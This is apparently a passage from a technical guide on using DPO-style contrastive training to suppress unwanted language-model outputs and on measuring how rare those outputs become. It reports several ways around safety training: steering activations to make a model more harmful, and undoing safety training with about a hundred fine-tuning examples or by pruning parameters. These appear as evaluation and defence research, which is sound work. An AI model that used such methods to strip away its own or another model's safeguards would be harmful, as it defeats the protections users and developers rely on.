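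With a gate, the positive gained likelihood in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The gate wasn't always necessary. With LLaMA-7B, ungated DPO lowered the positive's log-likelihood by only 0.06 nats on one dataset and raised it by 1.13 nats on the other. These runs made five or six passes over the data, which gives displacement more time to develop than the single pass many developers use. Gated models won 52% to 69% of comparisons with their ungated versions, but the test had only 30 prompts, so it is unclear how much the gate improves actual replies.

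### Conserving the pair's total probability

Im and colleagues looked at which tokens are responsible when a positive becomes less likely. After DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probabilities of most tokens had moved by less than 2.5 nats, but that of the worst-affected token in a reply had typically fallen by about 10 nats, so a few outliers caused much of the fall. The small change in most tokens' log-probabilities would explain how a model can write better replies even though its positives have become less likely.

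Their remedy, N-DPO, penalises changes in the combined probability of the two replies. Let $\bar P(y)$ be the geometric mean of a reply's token probabilities. The penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar P(y^+)+\bar P(y^-)}{\bar P_{\text{ref}}(y^+)+\bar P_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)^2$$

Suppose both replies start with probability 0.4. If training moves the positive to 0.5 and the negative to 0.3, the total is still 0.8 and the penalty is zero. If they both fall, to 0.3 and 0.2, the penalty is $0.22\lambda$. The penalty therefore discourages the model from moving probability out of the pair while still letting it move probability from the negative to the positive.

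When the total has dropped, the penalty raises the probabilities of the tokens in both replies, pushing hardest on the logits of unlikely tokens. This helps restore the outliers in the positive reply, but it may also restore the insult in the negative one, much like SLIME's floor. N-DPO also averages over tokens, which makes it weaker against one-word faults in long replies.

On AlpacaEval 2, N-DPO beat DPO by 1.8 points with Mistral, 3.3 with Llama and 0.9 with OLMo. It also protected general ability better. DPO lowered the average of the seven tests by 2.80 points for Mistral, 3.25 for Llama and 1.58 for OLMo, while N-DPO lowered Mistral's average by only 0.98 and raised Llama's by 3.04 and OLMo's by 0.72. N-DPO's results were more consistent than those of DPOP or the likelihood term.

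The penalty worked less reliably with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses average log-probabilities and no reference model. It raised OLMo's win rate from 5.2% to 8.7%, but the average on the seven tests fell by 4.81 points instead of 0.73. The penalty also adds a setting to tune, though Im and colleagues found that N-DPO was not very sensitive to its value.

### Replacing the KL divergence

The KL penalty behind DPO only weakly protects against the model drifting from its reference. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) explains this by showing that the final DPO loss is equally consistent with a second objective, which penalises movement only on replies in the training data. Replies outside the data can then gain probability without any penalty.

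They also show that the choice of divergence matters. Let $t$ be a reply's current probability divided by its reference probability. Many divergences have the form

$$D_f = \sum_y P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t)$$

and KL corresponds to $f(t) = t\log t$. The minimum of that function is at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, so the penalty on a reply in the data is lowest when the reply has lost 63% of its probability. Under a mild assumption, the best solutions to the second objective let every reply in the data, positive or negative, fall at least that far. A divergence can prevent this only if the minimum of $f$ is at 1 or above. For the mathematics of DPO to work, the slope of $f$ also has to go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero.

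The function $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$ meets both conditions and leads to a loss called SquaredPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Squared}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[a_+e^{-a_+} - a_-e^{-a_-}]\bigr)$$

If the positive's probability halves, $a_+$ is −0.69, but the loss counts it as −1.39. A hundredfold fall counts as −460 instead of −4.6, so the loss penalizes large falls very heavily. The same factor abruptly ends the pressure on the negative. With $\beta$ at 0.01 and an unchanged positive, the loss is almost zero once the negative is 200 times less likely, whereas in DPO the pair would still carry nearly full weight.

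Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and compared its summaries with those of the untrained model. A score of 50% means no improvement:

| Passes over the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the collapse, but it hardly improved the model at any point. After one pass, DPO was slightly ahead here and on both general chat benchmarks, though Pipano and colleagues had not tuned the settings for SquaredPO. The positives still lost some probability, which is consistent with the theory because the condition on the minimum is necessary but may not be sufficient. SquaredPO looks more useful as protection for long runs than as a replacement for DPO in short ones, though the main results cover only one model and one dataset.

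### Making the negatives likely first

Ren proposes fine-tuning the model on the negatives as well as the positives before DPO begins. In the test of the squeezing effect, other replies then lost probability more slowly during DPO. The method needs no new loss and no reward model.

Ren compared the resulting text with that of a model that had fine-tuned only on the positives. The table gives the share of comparisons that the two-reply version won:

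| Passes of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The first row shows that imitating the negatives made the model slightly worse before DPO. After DPO, it was the better model, although the judges disagreed about the size of its lead.

Mouiche and Bahi had less success with the idea. On Pythia-410M, the extra stage reduced the fall in the log-probability of unrelated replies from 27.6 to 20.3 nats, but the log-probability of the positive still fell by 12.2 nats, about as much as without the stage. When they also added the version of the gate that responds to the least likely tokens, the log-probability of the positive rose by 1.2 nats.

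Training the model to imitate the negatives before DPO makes most sense when they come from another model. A model is already likely to produce its own mistakes, so there is less to gain from imitating them. When the negatives are insults or dangerous instructions, this first stage also deliberately makes the model worse, and any harm that DPO fails to undo will remain in the finished model.

### What to try first, and which curves to watch

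None of these studies compared all the safeguards on one narrow fault, so the best order is partly a matter of judgement. It makes sense to begin with those that cost least and are easiest to reverse:

1. Make one pass over the pairs, save several checkpoints, and test a larger $\beta$. In Antislop, changing $\beta$ alone removed nearly all of DPO's damage to quality, at some cost in suppression.
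2. If a program can locate the fault, train on that token alone, with several alternatives and a margin cut-off.
3. If the fault needs whole replies and the positives lose likelihood, leave formatting tokens out of the loss and add a small likelihood term. The positives should be at least as good as the model's usual output.
4. If the negatives are unlikely from the start, replace them with the model's own mistakes. If that isn't possible, use a gate or a fixed target margin.
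5. If general ability still falls, try N-DPO. SquaredPO is worth testing when the run needs several passes.
6. Keep fine-tuning on the negatives for harmless faults in borrowed text.

To choose between these steps, the developer should use held-out prompts to track the log-likelihoods of positives, negatives and unrelated replies, and the log-probability of the model's most likely token, summed over positions. The developer should also sample text from the model at each checkpoint and score it.

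| What the curves show | Likely fault | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The margin grows while positives and negatives both fall | Likelihood displacement | Small likelihood term on the positives |
| The top choices gain while unrelated replies fall | Squeezing | More likely negatives, or a gate |
| A few tokens in each positive fall by about 10 nats and the rest barely move | Outlier tokens | N-DPO |
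| More pairs are in the right order, but writing quality drops | Overtraining | Earlier checkpoint, larger $\beta$ or a margin cut-off |
| Positives rise, but the margin stops growing | The likelihood term dominates | Smaller $\alpha$ |
| Negatives stop falling while the fault is still common | The safeguard is too strong | Weaker penalty or a larger target margin |

If the positives have lost probability after the first pass, a developer should change the settings before training further, because more passes are unlikely to restore it. In Pipano and colleagues' DPO run, 99.6% of the positives that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three.

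## Testing whether the bad outputs have become rare

Training curves can show signs of damage, but a developer needs fresh samples to measure how often the model still produces the fault. The prompts should be new, and the sampling settings should match those that users will get. The developer should also run every test on the model from before training, because a failure rate is hard to interpret without a baseline.

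### Two kinds of failure rate

The per-sample rate is the share of outputs that are bad. An "at least one in $k$" rate, like Click's score of 0.084 in 25 attempts, is the share of prompts that yield at least one bad output in $k$ attempts. If every prompt carried the same risk, Click's score would correspond to a per-sample rate of about 0.35%.

Prompts differ in how often they produce toxic replies, though, and 0.35% is the lowest per-sample rate that fits Click's score. If 8.4% of the prompts produced a toxic reply every time and the rest never did, the score would still be 0.084, but 8.4% of all replies would be toxic. A developer who has already labelled the 25 replies to each prompt can report both the score and the share of all replies that are toxic.

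Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how far the two can diverge. They gave five chat models 313 harmful requests, with no wording designed to get round safety training. They took one reply per request by always choosing the most probable token, then drew 10,000 random replies per request, and a judge model marked the harmful ones:

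| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, most probable tokens | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many attempts, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would put the last column at 63% for a model that gave only harmless replies. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this judge makes such mistakes less often, at least on Olmo's replies.

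A model's failure rate can also depend on how a prompt is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more provocative. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure rate on one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, was roughly 1 in 8 million, but it was 28% on the worst rewording. A test set with only one version of each prompt can therefore miss most of the risk.

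### How many clean samples are enough

A batch with no failures does not prove a rate of zero. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which a clean batch of $n$ samples would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs 3,000 clean samples. Only 1,000 clean samples would be weak evidence, because a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce them 37% of the time. If the 3,000 samples include one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/$n$, or 1 in 630.

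The samples also have to be independent, which in practice means using a different prompt for each. Twenty-five replies to each of 120 prompts make 3,000 samples, but they test only 120 prompts. Even if all 3,000 are clean, up to 2.5% of the prompts that users type could reliably trigger the fault.

The usual 95% interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable when the observed rate $\hat p$ is near zero, and it has zero width when the count is zero. Zhao and colleagues instead used bootstrapping when they estimated the low failure rates of models trained with RePULSe. Bootstrapping resamples the results with replacement thousands of times and records how much the estimate varies. But if the results contain no failures, neither does any resample, and the interval again has zero width, so 3/$n$ is the safer upper limit.

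### Estimating rates too low to sample

The same rule requires three million samples with no failures to bound the failure rate at one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion as too low to measure by plain sampling.

Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model instead. They average the model's internal activations over unsafe examples and over safe ones, and add the difference to the activations while the model writes. This makes harmful replies more common without any training. They then correct for the change with importance weights, much as RePULSe does:

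$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $P$ is the model under test, $Q$ is the unsafe version, and $h$ is 1 for a reply that the judge marks as harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 400 of 1,000 replies from $Q$ are harmful, and each of those 400 is 4,000 times less likely under $P$ than under $Q$. The estimated rate of harmful replies from $P$ is then (400 × 1/4,000)/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A thousand direct samples from $P$ would probably contain no harmful replies.

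These estimates matched direct sampling on harmful requests and on tests of flattery and invented facts, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the method needs access to the model's weights, and it can badly underestimate the rate if $Q$ rarely produces the kinds of failures that $P$ does. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing $P$'s probabilities into $Q$'s, or by letting $Q$ write only the opening tokens. They checked the estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, which is too few to confirm a rate like 1 in 8 million.

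Another approach is to keep the original model and spend more of the sampling on replies that seem to be heading for a failure. Training a model to spot such replies is difficult because ordinary sampling yields so few failures to learn from (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid this training by reading signals from the model's internal representations. They found the method more efficient and reliable than direct sampling.

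Estimates for individual prompts can also help forecast the worst case after release. If a share $F$ of prompts have a failure rate below some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds it is $1-F^n$. If $F$ is 99%, the chance is 63% for 100 new prompts. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the other 70% well. However, they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. Entirely new requests would be harder to predict.

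### A second label function and human readers

The developer needs to test with a different classifier from the one used in training, which would miss the same bad outputs again. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* applied this rule to its output filter, which sampled up to four continuations and stopped at the first that its own classifier rated almost certainly harmless. The paper then measured toxicity with Perspective API. On toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.87 to 0.31, so most of the improvement remained when measured with a different classifier. The remaining 0.31 includes prompts for which the filter found no acceptable continuation, as well as text that the two classifiers rated differently.

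Two classifiers can miss the same bad outputs, especially if both learned from online comments, so people have to read some of the outputs. The same team collected at least three ratings for each of 300 continuations per model. Few continuations had high toxicity scores, so the team included more of them and weighted the ratings to compensate. People agreed that the interventions had reduced toxicity. But after the strongest interventions, they often disagreed with the classifier about the outputs it still scored as toxic.

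People can find false alarms by reading the high-scoring outputs, but the bad outputs that the classifier misses are among those it passes, and finding them takes a lot of reading. If people read 300 unflagged replies and find no insult, the upper bound from the 3/$n$ rule is still 1% of all unflagged replies, which may be more insults than the classifier flagged in total.

The team also noticed that cutting outputs off after a fixed number of tokens could split a harmless word and leave what looked like a swear word, which the classifier flagged. The classifier agreed more closely with human ratings on longer samples with complete sentences.

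### Looking for what replaced the fault

A count of "Elara" would fall to zero if the model switched to "Kaelen" in every story. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, offer a measure that catches this. It is the probability that two characters drawn at random from a batch of stories have the same name:

$$\text{SR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

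Here $c_i$ is the number of characters with name $i$, and $N$ is the total number of characters. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the others all have different names, the score is 12/90, or 0.13. If four are called Kaelen instead after training, the score is still 0.13.

The measure then splits into known and emergent repetition. Known repetition comes from names that made up at least 2% of the characters before the intervention, and emergent repetition comes from all other names. In the example, known repetition fell from 0.13 to zero and emergent repetition rose from zero to 0.13.

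Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested prompting strategies, not training. One gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. Another had the model propose several sets of names for each story, kept a running count of the names already used, and rejected any that became too common. These are averages over 19 models:

| Strategy | Known repetition | Emergent repetition | Total |
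|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.070 | 0.003 | 0.073 |
| List of banned names | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Several proposals and a running count | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The list moved some of the repetition to new names. Gemma, for instance, began naming characters Hemlock. But total repetition still fell by more than three-quarters. The names also became stranger. In English stories, the share of characters whose names appear in official name records fell from 52% to 20%.

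The study mentions the same shift in a Gemma model trained with FTPO, the token-level loss from Antislop. The evidence that training causes the shift is weaker, because the study's example, the name Fitzwilliam, comes from a run in which the model's prompt also listed banned names. After training, the model's most common English sentence opening appeared half as often, but its most common Spanish opening appeared as often as before. A developer who trains on English outputs should therefore also test other languages.

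The split into known and emergent repetition could work for other faults if the developer can sort outputs into types. For Click, the types would be kinds of reply, and the model's stock change of subject would count as emergent repetition if it became more common after training. The developer can use outputs of unwanted emergent types as negatives in another round of training.

### Permitted use and over-refusal

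Ideally, a model avoids an unwanted word or phrase in ordinary writing but still uses it when a request calls for it, such as when a user wants a story about a character called Elara or asks why a phrase is insulting. Paech and colleagues tested this by asking for a 500-word story that used a banned phrase exactly three times.

Their sampler came close to this ideal at a moderate setting, blocking about 90% of the banned phrases in ordinary stories but allowing all of them on request. When a banned phrase appears, the sampler multiplies the probability of its first token by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is the strength of the ban. In one example, a user wants an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the next candidate, "mural", has 0.0005. With $s$ at 0.2, "tapestry" drops to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times the probability of "mural", so the sampler allows it.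 Paech and colleagues describe FTPO as passing the test too. A trained model has no such rule and has to learn from its examples when a phrase belongs, so the test is more important after training.

Over-refusal is a broader version of the problem, in which the model avoids a whole subject or declines harmless requests. To test for it, the developer can write harmless prompts that share vocabulary with the training prompts, such as a request for advice on apologising after calling a friend stupid. The label function should check whether the reply did what the user asked. A toxicity classifier can't detect over-refusal, because it rates a refusal as non-toxic.

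A model can also become worse at writing about a subject without ever refusing to, as detoxified models did with text that mentions minorities. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* measured such losses by sorting human-written passages by subject and checking how well each model predicted them. A developer can run the same test before and after contrastive training and look for subjects on which prediction has worsened much more than average.

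### General damage and the limits of perplexity

Benchmarks of knowledge and arithmetic can reveal a loss of general ability, but the tests should also include outputs of the length users will request. In Antislop, DPO did the most harm in long stories. The tests should also measure diversity both within an output and across outputs. In the study of character names, one strategy cut the repetition of names by 95%, but none changed a standard score for varied wording by more than 0.008, because names are too small a share of the words to affect such a score.

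Perplexity is a poor guide to quality because it penalises any surprising word. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (Nguyen, 2021) compares "she takes the bus to school" with "she takes the yacht to school". If the scoring model gives "bus" a probability of 0.2 and "yacht" 0.0002, and the other words have the same probabilities in both versions, "yacht" more than triples the sentence's perplexity, although it may make the better story. A model that has learned to choose predictable words will score well. Perplexity can also miss contradictions. In another of Nguyen's examples, a shop's chatbot replies that the shop will open at the weekend and then that it will close on Saturday. Perplexity can miss the contradiction because each statement is ordinary by itself.

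The perplexity of human text under the trained model has a different weakness. Zheng and colleagues compared Click with SimCTG, another contrastive method, in their repetition task:

| | SimCTG | Click |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of human text | 23.82 | 31.80 |
| Repeated three-word sequences in generated text | 63.3% | 7.4% |
| Share of human votes for better text overall | 0.09 | 0.55 |

SimCTG predicted human text better but wrote much worse text when it always chose the most probable token. A model can predict the next word of human text well and still get stuck when it continues its own text. Perplexity is therefore most useful for detecting change. The developer can have a separate model measure the perplexity of human replies and of the trained model's replies to the same prompts. The trained model's replies may be bland or repetitive if their perplexity is far lower than that of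 the human replies, and incoherent if it is far higher.

### Removed or only made unlikely?

A model that passes the test of permitted use can still produce the unwanted output. This is intended when the output is a stock name, but it is more worrying when the output is dangerous instructions, especially if the developer publishes the weights and anyone can train the model further. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe alignment as pushing undesirable responses into the tails of the output distribution, where they are still possible.

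Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside GPT-2 medium before and after DPO had made it less toxic. At each layer, part of the model adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to its representation $h$ of the text so far:

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot h)$$

Each vector $v_i$ makes certain words more likely, and its key $k_i$ determines which contexts switch it on. The function $f$ is close to zero for most negative inputs and grows with positive ones. Lee and colleagues found vectors that promote swear words and insults. They then trained GPT-2 with DPO on pairs of its own outputs, using a classifier to steer it towards toxic text for the negatives.

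DPO lowered the average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Small changes elsewhere had shifted $h$ so that it matched the toxic keys less well, which made the vectors less active. To confirm this, Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of the keys by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, with no loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. This is strong evidence that the toxic vectors still worked, but the test does not measure how easily the behaviour would return in normal use, because the edit also amplifies the vectors beyond their original strength.

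The explanation fits newer models less well. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, call each pair of key and vector a neuron. They took four models from before DPO, set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to its level after DPO, and left everything else alone:

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
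|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |

Lower activation of the toxic neurons explains at most a quarter of the improvement. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced toxicity and the others increased it, for a net reduction. Yang and colleagues therefore disagree with the earlier study about where the change happens, but they too found that DPO barely altered the vectors themselves. This is consistent with the unsafe versions of safety-trained models that Angell and colleagues built, in which adding one vector to the activations made harmful replies more common without retraining.

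Suppressed behaviour can come back. Lee and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which researchers undid safety training through further training, sometimes with as few as 100 examples. Yang and colleagues cite a study that undid it by removing 3% of a model's parameters, chosen for that purpose. Both results concern safety training in general, and a narrow fault such as a stock phrase may behave differently.

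A developer who plans to release the weights, or to fine-tune the model again, can test whether further fine-tuning brings the fault back. The developer can fine-tune one copy briefly on harmless text, such as customer-service conversations, to check whether the fault returns by accident. They can fine-tune another copy on a few dozen examples of the fault, then a few hundred, and estimate the failure rate again after each step. Any model will learn a fault from enough examples, so the test needs a control, ideally a similar model that never had the fault. If the fault returns in the trained model after far fewer examples than the control needs to learn it, the contrastive training probably left most of the ability in place.
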